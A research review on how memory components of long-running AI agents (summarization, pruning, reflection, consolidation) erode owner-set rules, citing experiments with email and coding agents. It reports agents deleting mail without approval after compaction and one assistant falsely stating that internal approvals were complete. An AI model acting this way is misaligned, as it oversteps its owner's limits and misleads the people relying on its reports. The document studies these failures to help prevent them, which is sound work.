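In another of Zave's examples, where a call should go depends on facts outside the network. Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk, a call for Alice should go on to Carol's phone. But if Carol is Bob's secretary, and Alice is borrowing Bob's office while he is on vacation, the call should stop at Bob's phone. The features and settings are identical in both cases. Zave concludes that "the boundary between good and bad interactions is often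 subjective."

In an email assistant, the reflector, which stores lessons, and the retriever, which recalls them, can interact usefully or harmfully. If the stored lesson is that the owner files receipts at the end of each month, recalling it on the 31st is useful. If the lesson is that the owner trusts the assistant's choices, recalling it may lead the assistant to delete mail without asking. To distinguish these cases, a test has to include the owner's wishes.

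### Accidents in which no component failed

Safety engineers have found the same problem in physical systems. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes an accident at a chemical plant in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the program should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only just started to increase the cooling water. The water kept flowing at a low rate, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere through a relief valve.

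All the components worked as specified, and more reliable ones would not have prevented the accident. Leveson's later book, *Engineering a Safer World*, calls this a component interaction accident. Another example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during descent, which was expected. The software treated the signals as a sign of landing, as its engineers had been told to expect, and shut down the engines too early.

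The book defines a failure as a component not performing its intended function, which is determined by its requirements. By this definition, a spacecraft can crash without any component failing. The mistake in these cases was in the design of the whole system. Similarly, a summarizer that leaves out "ask before deleting anything" has not failed if its only requirement is to write a short text that lets the current task continue. Making it better at that job might not preserve the rule.

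Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, discuss two properties that the sociologist Charles Perrow believed make such accidents inevitable. One is interactive complexity, the potential for parts to affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, in which a change in one part quickly affects many others. An agent's shared state couples its components tightly, since one edit can reach every component that later reads the text. Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic, because designers can reduce both properties. For example, air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct their mistakes.

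### Components without clear specifications

The chemical plant's program at least had requirements that an investigator could check. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) explains what changes when components learn their behaviour from examples. It starts with a program that computes taxes in three steps: income, deductions and the text of the return. Each step is either right or wrong for the input it receives. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault is in the income step. Correcting that step may reveal errors elsewhere, but it should never make the whole program less correct.

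They contrast this with a system that writes captions for photographs, which Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied in detail. The system has three learned components:

- A detector lists words for what may be in the image, with a confidence score for each.
- A language model writes 500 likely sentences from those words without seeing the image.
- A ranker compares the sentences with the image and chooses one.

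Nobody can write down exactly what makes a caption correct, so it is often impossible to tell which component caused a bad one. One photograph of a cake received the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although it showed no blender. Any of three components could have prevented the error. The detector listed "blender" with a middling score of 0.57, the language model turned the word into an implausible sentence, and the ranker chose that sentence despite the score.

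Correcting a component could even make the result worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer, and the caption put the bear on top of a computer. The researchers removed the wrong word and gave full confidence to the objects that were in the picture. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, though the picture contained no person. The language model apparently gave a bear in glasses such a low probability that it added a person wearing them.

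Such reversals were exceptions. Nushi and colleagues paid people to correct the components' outputs for 1,000 images and asked others to judge the captions. At first, 57.8 percent of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting only the detector raised this to 68.0 percent, only the language model to 59.3 percent, and only the ranker to 73.6 percent. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9 percent. The separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points and the combined gain was 29.1, so on average the components behaved almost as if they were independent. A correction can therefore improve the average while making particular captions worse.

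An agent's memory could have a similar reversal. Suppose the email assistant has stored the reflector's invented rule "newsletters need no confirmation", but its retriever is too poor to find it, so the assistant keeps asking for confirmation. An engineer then improves the retriever, which finds the rule, and the assistant stops asking. The retriever now works better, but its earlier failures had kept the reflector's mistake from affecting the owner.

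### When several programs edit the same text

Kästner and colleagues also give an example without learning, which is closer to how an agent's memory works. WordPress is a program for running blogs, and its plugins can rewrite a post before readers see it. One plugin replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with the weather. Another replaces the characters ":]" with a smiley face. Both work if the weather plugin runs first. If the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the end of the weather tag, so the weather plugin can't find the tag and readers see "[:weather" followed by a smiley face.

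Both plugins did their jobs, but the second received text that the first had already changed. Better descriptions of each plugin would not solve this. Nobody could use the two together if each required the original post as input, and developers could promise almost nothing about the result if their plugins had to work after any possible change to the post. Somebody has to look at the particular combination and choose an order.

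Order could matter in the same way for the email assistant. If the reflector runs before compaction, it reads the owner's rule and the forty approved deletions, and might conclude that the owner wants to be asked and usually says yes. If it runs after a summary has dropped the rule, it reads only that the owner approved forty deletions, and might conclude that newsletters can be deleted. Either lesson would look reasonable in the assistant's notes, so a reader would have a harder time noticing the wrong one than a mangled weather tag.

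Kästner and colleagues point out that most plugins work well together. People divide complex systems into parts because they cannot think about everything at once, and although the divisions are imperfect, they usually cause little trouble. So the possibility that an agent's parts interact is weak evidence that they interact harmfully.

### How well the comparison fits agent memory

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. They ran essentially the same test as the telephone engineers on a Qwen3-32B agent whose memory, prompts, skills (reusable instructions for a kind of task) and tools change with experience. No attacker was involved. For each pair of updates to different components, they ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They kept only the pairs in which the original agent was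 safe and each update alone left it safe and useful.

In one benchmark, 22 of 157 such pairs (14 percent) produced unsafe behaviour when combined. In the other two, 2 of 11 (18 percent) and 19 of 1,243 (1.5 percent) did. The researchers also found 18 sets of three updates in which each update and each pair was safe but all three together were unsafe, so checking every pair would have missed them.

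The wide range suggests that the rate depends heavily on the tasks, so none of these percentages should be applied to agents in general. The experiment also measured violations of the benchmarks' safety criteria and did not track what happens to an owner's rule over weeks of summaries. But it shows that updates that pass separate checks can still fail together in an agent harness.

Zave's point about subjectivity applies to the paper's own example. One update adds Bob to a group that may use the bank accounts on a list, and another adds an account to the list. Together, the updates give Bob access to that account. This is a failure if nobody wanted Bob to have access, but it could also be the reason somebody added him to the group.

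Zhang and colleagues also calculate that with 100 stored items in each of three components, there are 1,030,000 ways to combine items from at least two of them, and that adding one more memory creates another 10,200. A telephone company knew when it was releasing a new feature, but an agent may write several new notes in an afternoon, and each could interact with everything it has already stored.

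Like telephone features, agent skills are developed separately. OpenClaw has a public registry of community-published skills, whose developers cannot know which other skills a user will install. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, notes that skills also share a limited token budget. A long skill could therefore trigger the next compaction sooner, as a large inbox may have done for Summer Yue, and the summary could then drop a rule unrelated to that skill's instructions.

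An agent's components can be separate even when the same language model writes the summaries, draws the lessons and chooses the actions, because the model receives different instructions and different text for each job. For example, the reflector cannot take account of a rule that the summarizer has removed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that treating a large model as a single component only appears to reduce the interactions, because many components and human decisions are still inside it.

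*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. It tested all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. With Llama-3.1-8B on a question-answering benchmark, tools alone scored 0.233 and all five components together scored 0.177. A formula that gave each component the same effect in every combination explained 92 percent of the variation in scores. This suggests that the full set scored lower mainly because some components were bad for the task, not because the components interfered with each other. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference between the full set and the best smaller set almost disappeared.

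Liu's result is a good reason not to attribute every decline to interactions, and stronger models may handle more components. The result is less relevant to value drift, because each task lasted at most four steps and the score measured correct answers, not whether the agent kept to a rule.

The comparison with telephones is weakest in three places, the first of which is the specification. Engineers can state precisely that Alice's phone must not connect to Carol's, but "keep what matters" is a vague requirement for a summarizer. Even a rule that looks clear can be vague. *No Attack Required* (2026) observes that limits written in ordinary language are ambiguous and that different runs of the same agent may interpret them differently. The φ in the formal test then has no fixed meaning.

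A telephone switch with the same features should also respond to the same sequence of events in the same way each time, but a language model's output can vary randomly, so it may keep a rule in one summary and drop it from the next. The formal test then gives a probability instead of a yes or no.

The most important difference is that an agent's errors can persist. When a telephone call ends, the next one starts with the same features and settings. Many of the systems that Calder and colleagues reviewed resolved conflicts by ending the call, which at worst annoyed the people on the line. An agent's components change the text they will later read, so ending a session does not undo a bad summary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that joint failures in groups of agents often need time to emerge, spread and grow, and that question-and-answer tests generally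 miss them.

Leveson's work offers a closer parallel to this gradual change. Before the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, managers had cut refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce. Together these decisions left the plant in a state where a small error could cause a catastrophe, though no single one had made it unsafe. Leveson argues that pressure to be efficient tends to erode safety measures, and that this erosion is predictable because it results from optimization. An agent's memory components are also optimized for efficiency, and a rule such as "ask before deleting" takes up space and slows the work down. If the parallel holds, an agent's rules should lose checks more often than they gain them.

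## How do summarizing and pruning remove an agent's rules?

A summarizer tends to leave out a standing rule because the agent can continue its task without it. A pruner that deletes the oldest text removes the rule because it was stated early. In the main experiment on this problem, agents never broke a rule while they could read it, but after one compaction they broke it in 30 percent of trials. This rate varies widely with the model that writes the summary, the kind of rule and the space allowed. Long contexts may also weaken a model's attention to rules that are still there, but that is a separate problem, and there is less evidence for it.

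### Why a rule looks expendable

Summarizers follow written prompts, which are mostly about progress on the task. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints one from Anthropic's documentation. It calls for a summary of the current state, the next steps and anything learned, so that the model can "continue to make progress towards solving the task", but it does not mention rules.

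Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. It needs a rule such as the email assistant's "only to continue correctly", so the summary may leave the rule out.

They offer this as a hypothesis, but it fits what they found in 44 real coding sessions. A language model extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction and checked whether the next summary still contained them. The summaries lost 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, 36 percent of those about how to work, and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. A half-built feature remains in the project's files, so an agent can reread them and work out what the user wanted, but an instruction not to touch a folder may exist only in the conversation. Similarly, the assistant can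 see from an inbox which newsletters remain, but not that the owner wants it to ask.

A summarizer can omit rules even when it is told to keep them. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, prompts its summarizer to include "constraints, or preferences that should persist". Salle and colleagues used this prompt in tasks where an agent had to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Three rules forbade copying the original program, using the internet, and submitting anything but original work. On average, a summary by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules, one by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and one by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The cheating that occurred began before the first summary, so the omissions did not start it. The cheating may even have caused the omissions, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it.

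Labelling a rule as important helps it survive summarization a little. Wang and colleagues inserted a rule into long agent histories and had gpt-oss-120b summarize them with Anthropic's prompt. Labelling the rule as an important constraint raised its survival rate from 9 to 22 percent. OpenClaw's prompt has a separate heading for constraints and preferences, but even with that prompt and the same label, only 38 percent of the rules survived.

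Pruners are cruder than summarizers. When Wang and colleagues kept only the last five turns of a history, almost none of the rules from its beginning remained. Other pruners clear old tool results but leave messages alone. This keeps rules the owner typed but removes rules the agent read in a policy file, because file contents reach the model as tool results.

### From 0 to 30 percent after one compaction

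Shiyang Chen built the benchmark in *Governance Decay* to test whether losing a rule changes what an agent does. In each episode, the agent first receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Harmless work follows until the history exceeds its length limit. The user then asks for something that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The agent has to respond with a single tool call, which a program checks for the forbidden effect, in this case an email to an outside address. The tools are simulated, so no email goes out.

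There are nine such tasks. Chen ran each one three times per condition with each of seven models from different developers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.6-27B. In three conditions, the agent worked with no rule, with the rule fully visible, or with a history that the harness had compacted. Four other conditions tested deliberate attacks and a countermeasure. The total was 1,323 episodes, of which 189 tested ordinary compaction.

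No model broke the rule while it was in their context. The violation rate rose to 30 percent after one compaction, compared with 47 percent when models had no rule, so compaction undid nearly two thirds of the rule's effect.

Rates varied widely between models. After compaction, DeepSeek and Kimi broke the rule in 59 percent of episodes, GPT-5.4-mini in 41 percent, Qwen in 30, Claude in 19, Gemini in 4 and GLM in none. DeepSeek did worse after compaction than with no rule (37 percent). That difference was 16 violations versus 10, in 27 episodes each, and could easily be chance, but Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule against it.

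For five of the models, a separate language model judged whether the rule had survived in the compacted text. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it survived and in 38 percent of the 315 where it was lost. These totals include the attack conditions, so they do not show how often an ordinary summary loses a rule. Chen also had three judges vote on 81 compaction episodes. The result was almost the same, with no violations in the 18 episodes where the rule survived and violations in 40 percent of the other 63. One of the three judges was useless because it marked every rule as lost.

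### Which rules the agents broke

Five of the nine tasks used company rules that a model could not have guessed: no email to outsiders, English only, status reports through a set channel, one approved region for deployments, and no purchases above $100. The other four used norms that training already covers, such as not deleting a production database or disclosing a customer's Social Security number. After compaction, agents broke the company rules in 50 percent of episodes and the general norms in 6 percent. They broke the English-only rule most often, in 67 percent of episodes. No agent disclosed the Social Security number or switched off the audit log.

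The summaries may have treated both kinds of rule the same way, because a model can still follow general norms from its training after a summary loses them. Training doesn't supply specific rules like the $100 limit, so a model that has lost that limit has nothing to indicate that a $150 purchase is a problem.

As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. The main experiment deliberately used a tight limit. Violations might be far below 30 percent in a harness that allows long summaries, although a real history of several weeks would also have more to fit into each summary.

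Chen then compared four ways of compacting. Keeping only the most recent turns led to violations in 38 percent of episodes, hierarchical summaries in 36 percent, and an ordinary summary in 26 percent. Keeping the beginning and the end of the history led to no violations. It worked because the benchmark's rule always appears at the beginning. It would probably drop a rule that an owner adds in the middle of a long session.

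The same failure appeared with memory components from existing agent frameworks, in runs of 20 episodes each:

- With a summarizing memory in LangGraph, DeepSeek broke the rule in 65 percent of episodes.
- With the summarizer that LangMem supplies, DeepSeek broke it in 95 percent and GLM in 70 percent.
- With an AutoGen buffer that keeps only recent messages, DeepSeek broke it every time.

GLM's 70 percent is striking because the model had broken no rules after compaction in the main experiment. A model that follows its rules in one harness may break them in another.

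All these results concern rules outside the system message, which some frameworks exempt from compaction. When Chen put the company rules in the system message, compaction caused no additional violations. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the same rules came from a user's instruction, 45 when they came from a memory entry, and 33 when they came from a tool result. Compaction may therefore remove rules that an owner gives in chat while leaving a developer's system prompt intact in the same harness.

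### The inbox, recreated

Wang and colleagues ran an experiment modelled on the deletion of Summer Yue's email. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using OpenClaw's prompt. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletions.

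In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30 of them. The summary kept the condition in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the condition (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 where it kept it (8 percent). The 37 percent is close to the 38 percent in *Governance Decay*, although the model, task and history length were different.

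When the user repeated the condition in the first message after compaction, with the same summaries and mailboxes, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have continued because a summary could also change the task. In one session, the summary had dropped the condition and turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional mail and spam. The agent would then have had both a repeated rule to wait and a summary that listed deletion as its task.

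The experiment makes Yue's explanation more credible by showing that ordinary compaction can produce the behaviour she described, but it cannot confirm that compaction caused what happened in her inbox.

### What removing and restoring the rule proves

A poor summary may lose other information along with the rules, and losing that information might explain the link between lost rules and violations. Chen therefore ran two ablations, experiments that change one part of a system and leave the rest alone.

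In one experiment, GLM-5.1 received the same request with three different histories. It never broke the rule when given an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens that included it. It broke the rule in 60 percent of episodes when given a summary that left the rule out, and in none when the rule was added back to that summary. The two summaries differed only in the rule, so its absence caused the violations. This is the best causal evidence available, though it comes from one model.

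The other ablation varied the model that writes the summary independently of the model that acts on it. Chen tested every combination of three models in these two roles on the five company rules, with 15 episodes per combination. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
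| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM seemed unaffected by compaction when it wrote its own summaries, but it broke the rule about half the time when it used DeepSeek's. It had followed the rule earlier because of what its own summaries contained, not because it was more cautious when it acted.

In Chen's table, both the summarizer and the acting model affect the violation rate, but the summarizer matters more. The average rate ranges from 9 percent (GLM) to 60 percent (DeepSeek) across summarizers, and from 29 percent (Claude) to 55 percent (DeepSeek) across acting models. Chen concludes that violations follow the summarizer and not the acting model, which is a stronger claim than the table supports. Each cell has only 15 episodes, so one episode changes a cell's rate by almost 7 percentage points, and the smaller differences in the table mean little.

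Some harnesses save money by having a cheaper model write the summaries. The owner may have chosen the acting model for its caution, but even a cautious model cannot apply a company rule that the cheaper model left out of the summary.

Small samples are a weakness throughout the paper, with only 27 episodes for each model and condition in the main experiment. In a larger run of 1,080 episodes on five of the models, compaction raised the violation rate by 37 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 31 to 43), so chance is not a plausible explanation for the overall effect. The size of the effect in ordinary use is much less certain, because the benchmark used tight summaries and required the agent to finish with one tool call, whereas a real assistant that was unsure could ask its owner a question.

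### Losses add up

An agent that runs for weeks compacts its history many times, and each new summary starts from the last one. Suppose that s₁ is the probability that a rule survives the first compaction, s₂ the probability that it survives the second if it survived the first, and so on. The probability that it is still there after n compactions is

P(n) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

No factor can be greater than 1, so P(n) cannot rise unless something outside the summary restores the rule. If a summarizer keeps a rule 90 percent of the time, the rule would have only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten compactions.

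In *Governance Decay*, violations rose from 0 percent without compaction to 78 percent after four rounds of it. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) measured the loss of the rules themselves. They wrote an 88-turn conversation about a software project and scattered 20 decisions through it, each stated once and in passing. For example, the client had vetoed the Redis database after an incident, the code had to use Python 3.11 because the client had not upgraded, and the program should retry a failed request seven times. They then had Claude summarize the conversation, added more work, and had it summarize again.

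| Compactions | Total compression | Decisions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% |
| 1 | 9 times | 91% |
| 2 | 17 times | 62% |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% |

These are averages over five runs. The three factors in the formula are about 0.91, 0.68 and 0.74, so the summarizer did well the first time but noticeably worse when it had to shorten its own summary.

The compression was severe, at a factor of 31. It reduced a conversation of about 23,000 characters to about 740, or 37 for each of the 20 decisions if the summary included nothing else. A longer summary would presumably have kept more of them. The paper also argues for a product-like alternative, an external store of separate facts called Knowledge Objects, which kept all 20 decisions in the same test.

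According to Zahn and Chana, the model expressed no doubt about the missing decisions and used ordinary defaults, such as three retries where the project required seven. But when they compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into a short summary and asked about 20 of them, Claude answered 40 percent correctly and said it did not have the information for the other 60 percent. A question about a missing fact reveals the gap, but an agent that has lost a rule about retries can write good code without noticing that anything is missing.

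The errors tended toward common practice partly because of the test's design. All 20 decisions were exceptions to common practice, so an agent that lost one would naturally fall back on it. The test included no rules that matched common practice, so it could not have detected drift away from it.

Salle and colleagues report a third case in which losses seem to accumulate. In their program-rebuilding tasks, the average summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules at the first compaction, 1.93 at the tenth and 2.65 at the thirtieth. But these averages combine three models that compacted at different rates. When the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. Most of the late summaries therefore came from Codex, whose summaries omitted 2.73 rules on average. Some of the rise probably reflects this change in the mix of models.

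Lost rules are hard to detect from the agents' task scores. More frequent compaction had no measurable effect on how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did the tasks.

### Deletion or inattention?

A rival explanation for why agents break old rules in long sessions is that the rule is still in the context window, but the model gives it less weight as more text follows it. Gamage (2026) tested this without deleting anything in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*.

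Each trial was a scripted session in which a model investigated a fault in a web application. On the second turn it read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Some required elements such as an incident number, and others banned elements such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns the user asked for a long report on the incident, and a program checked it against the rules. Mistral Large 3 included the incident number in every trial, but it obeyed the ban on bullet points in only 73 percent of trials at turn 5, 33 percent at turn 16 and 20 percent at turn 25.

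Gamage concludes that agents follow prohibitions less reliably as the context grows but continue to follow requirements, and attributes the decline to diluted attention. If this is right, many safety rules are at risk even in a harness that never compacts its context, because safety rules are often prohibitions.

The results are more mixed than the conclusion. The study covered 12 models and 4,416 trials, but the evidence about separate rules comes from only four models. Qwen 3.5 stopped following the ban on bullet points much as Mistral did, Nemotron's results went up and down, and Gemma 4 31B obeyed every rule at every length in the plain version of the test. Even Mistral mostly lost just two prohibitions, on bullet points and on code blocks, and still avoided the first person in at least 97 percent of trials. Qwen also broke one of the requirements more than half the time, leaving out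 the tag at the end of its reply.

Imitation could explain part of the decline. Once a model has used bullet points in one reply, that reply stays in its context as an example to copy. Gamage acknowledges that this may have inflated the failure rates. The same process might reinforce a rule like the email assistant's, because every request for approval stays in the history as an example. Compaction could then remove both the rule and the examples of following it.

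Length alone also seems an incomplete explanation. When Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools to the context of two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, violations increased. Neutral padding of similar length accounted for 38 percent of the increase in Gemini and none of it in Llama. The content of the added text apparently mattered more than its length.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, studied an earlier step, whether the rule reaches the model at all. He replayed recorded histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, at different levels of pressure:

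ρ = tokens of ordinary material ÷ tokens available for it

When ρ is above 1, the material no longer fits. A rule in the protected system message reached the model at every level up to ρ = 3, but the same rule in the ordinary history was often lost. One OpenHands setting kept the rule in the history in every case up to ρ = 0.75 and in none from ρ = 1 upward. An AutoGen setting kept it in only 15 percent of cases at ρ = 0.5 and never at higher levels. These are stress tests, since the original histories never went above ρ = 0.113. But they show that where a rule is stored can determine whether the model receives it at all, however well the model attends to its input.

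Santos-Grueiro also checked whether agents misbehave when the rule is missing, and his results differ from Chen's. In 90 runs with five models, the harness removed or damaged the rule 20 times, and no agent proposed a forbidden action. If each of those 20 runs had had the 38 percent risk of a violation found in *Governance Decay*, the chance of seeing none would have been below 1 in 10,000. The most likely reason for the difference is that the tool descriptions in all 90 runs hinted indirectly at the policy, whereas nothing else in the context supported Chen's company rules. A lost rule may do no harm if something else in the context implies the same restriction.

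Overall, the evidence is stronger for deletion than for inattention. Restoring one sentence to a summary brought violations back to zero, and no comparable experiment isolates the effect of inattention. But Chen's check for inattention used one model and 5,900 tokens, so it does not rule out inattention in longer histories, such as Gamage's sessions of up to about 35,000 tokens. The recreated inbox is more informative, because gpt-oss-120b kept to the owner's condition in all 100 sessions until the history reached 100,000 tokens. This comparison is also imperfect, because the message telling the agent to continue came only after compaction.

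To tell whether a component removed a rule or the model failed to follow it, an investigator can check whether the rule appears in the text the model received just before it acted. If it does, the model failed to follow it, which does not count as value drift.

The two faults may still be connected, because a summarizer is also a model reading a long text. Wang and colleagues found that up to about 90 percent of rules survived when a summarizer read agent histories of 10,000 tokens, and that survival fell as the histories grew to 100,000. In most of their tests, rules near the end of the history, close to the summarizer's own instructions, also survived more often than rules near the beginning. The summarizer's inattention could therefore cause it to delete rules that the acting model needs later. Compacting earlier would give the summarizer less to read, but it would also require more compactions,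 each of which could lose the rule. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, so it is unclear which effect would be larger over a session lasting several weeks.

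## How do reflection and consolidation teach an agent the wrong lessons?

Reflection and consolidation teach an agent the wrong lessons when they keep what worked but drop the circumstances in which it worked. A lesson can fit the episodes it came from and still be false as a general rule. In controlled experiments, models that kept rewriting their lessons got worse at puzzles they had solved before. Other agents became more willing to carry out harmful requests after learning only from harmless tasks. The evidence is more thorough for competence than for values, and little of either concerns a standing rule set by one owner.

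### From forty approvals to one lesson

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, a benchmark for personal assistants that learn from their work, divide the learning into two steps. In simplified form:

D(k) = reflect(A(k), H(k))

A(k+1) = promote(A(k), D(k))

H(k) is the history of episode k, and A(k) is the agent at that point, including its instructions, memory and tools. D(k) is the lesson the reflector draws. Promotion then writes the lesson into the files that will guide later tasks, using only the lesson and not the history.

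The email assistant's history contains the owner's request, the rule to ask before deleting, a list of forty old newsletters and the owner's approval to delete all forty. The reflector has to turn this history into a lesson for future tasks, and it writes, "The user is happy with deletions."

The inference is reasonable for similar proposals, because forty approvals out of forty are good evidence that the owner will approve the next one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance at (40 + 1) / (40 + 2), or 98 percent. An assistant that learned nothing from the approvals would be less helpful, since it might hesitate to suggest deleting the next batch of newsletters.

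But the lesson omits that all forty emails were newsletters, which are easy to replace, and that the owner saw the list first. The owner gave every approval in response to a question, so the history contains no evidence about how the owner feels when the assistant deletes mail without asking. A high approval rate also doesn't make asking unnecessary. Even if 98 percent were the right figure for all mail, the assistant would make about 24 unwanted deletions in every thousand, and one of them could be a contract.

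More conditions disappear after the reflector has finished. Promotion can store the sentence without noting that it is a guess based on one afternoon, so it looks like something the owner said. Consolidation might then merge it with two other notes, both accurate, which say that the owner likes a tidy inbox and dislikes interruptions. The result could be "The user prefers clean-ups without interruptions." This merged note contradicts the rule to ask first, although none of the three original notes did.

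*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes a similar process in online shopping, where a preference for fast checkout gradually becomes permission to skip the confirmation. Das and colleagues recorded a real example in which an assistant running on Kimi K2.5 added a line to its instruction file after a series of ordinary office tasks: "Approval needed → Assume standard delegation thresholds, note authority source". When the user later asked it to tell a supplier that a record was still pending, the assistant produced a document stating that the internal approvals were complete.

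### Nineteen puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved

Lessons about an owner's wishes are hard to mark as right or wrong. Puzzles have correct answers, so they show more clearly how repeated consolidation affects good information.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. The model saw pairs of coloured grids and had to write a program that turned the first grid of each pair into the second. The six kinds of puzzle differed in which objects the program had to pick out, such as the largest object or the objects inside a frame.

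GPT-5.4 solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. The researchers then showed it the same 19 puzzles one at a time, each with a correct solution, and had it update its memory after each one. After ten passes, it solved only 10 of the 19, or 53 percent. (The paper's text says it solved 54 percent, while the abstract says it failed 54 percent.) When GPT-5.4 instead wrote its memory from all 19 solutions at once, it solved 18. The solutions were the same in both conditions, so the larger loss came from updating the memory repeatedly.

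In one run of this kind, the memory had shrunk after 190 updates to a single entry, an instruction to treat the largest object as a frame, erase it along with everything outside it, and hollow out the objects inside. That procedure suits one kind of puzzle, but the researchers then gave GPT-5.4 a new puzzle that only required erasing every object of a certain colour. Its program was right on all ten test grids without the memory, but with the memory it looked for a frame, produced an empty grid and failed all ten.

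In a replication with ten runs, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.0 percent on the 19 puzzles after consolidating in one pass and 55.8 percent after consolidating in steps. Repeated updating therefore lowered the score by about 14 percentage points, compared with 42 in the original run. The rest of the drop from 100 percent could come from information lost in the first consolidation. It could also be a selection effect, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model had solved, and it might have failed some of them on another try. The researchers can't separate these explanations because the replication had no condition without memory.

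A larger set of 33 puzzles did have one. The researchers chose puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory.

| GPT-5.4, ten runs | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one pass of consolidation | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 |

A model that solves a puzzle half the time has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing it ten times in a row, so chance does not explain why GPT-5.4 stopped solving 11 puzzles after one pass. The average hardly showed this loss because the model got better at the other 22 puzzles, which it must have solved about 83 percent of the time. The memory had made GPT-5.4 more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others.

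### Newer models with control of their own memory

The problem may come from forcing a memory update after every puzzle. To test this, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave four newer models full control of their memory in OpenCode, a coding agent. The models could inspect, revise and delete entries over 400 steps. The table gives their accuracy on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
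|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first, reached their best score between steps 32 and 128, and then declined. The best score is the highest of several noisy measurements, so measuring from it exaggerates the decline. It is safer to compare the final scores with the scores without memory. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek finished 10 points below their no-memory scores, and GLM finished level with its own. Sonnet 5 kept a gain of 8 points, although the paper describes every model as falling to its starting level or below.

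Context length does not explain the decline. Accuracy fell by less than 4 points when the researchers padded the input of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens.

### Wrong groups, lost conditions and narrow experience

Zhang, Lin and colleagues trace the bad lessons to three causes, one of which is that the model merges episodes that do not belong together. When the model had to consolidate after every eight examples, it often combined different kinds of puzzle in one lesson. When it was free to keep raw examples, it could eventually tell the kinds apart, but its store held all six only after 568 examples. An email assistant might similarly group newsletters with conference invitations because both are bulk mail, and learn a lesson that is wrong for the invitations.

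Abstraction can also remove the conditions under which a correct lesson applies. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, an agent learned from tasks where it picked up an object and put it somewhere. The more it consolidated those lessons, the more they misled it in tasks where it had to clean the object first. The lesson "The user is happy with deletions" likewise omits the conditions under which it holds.

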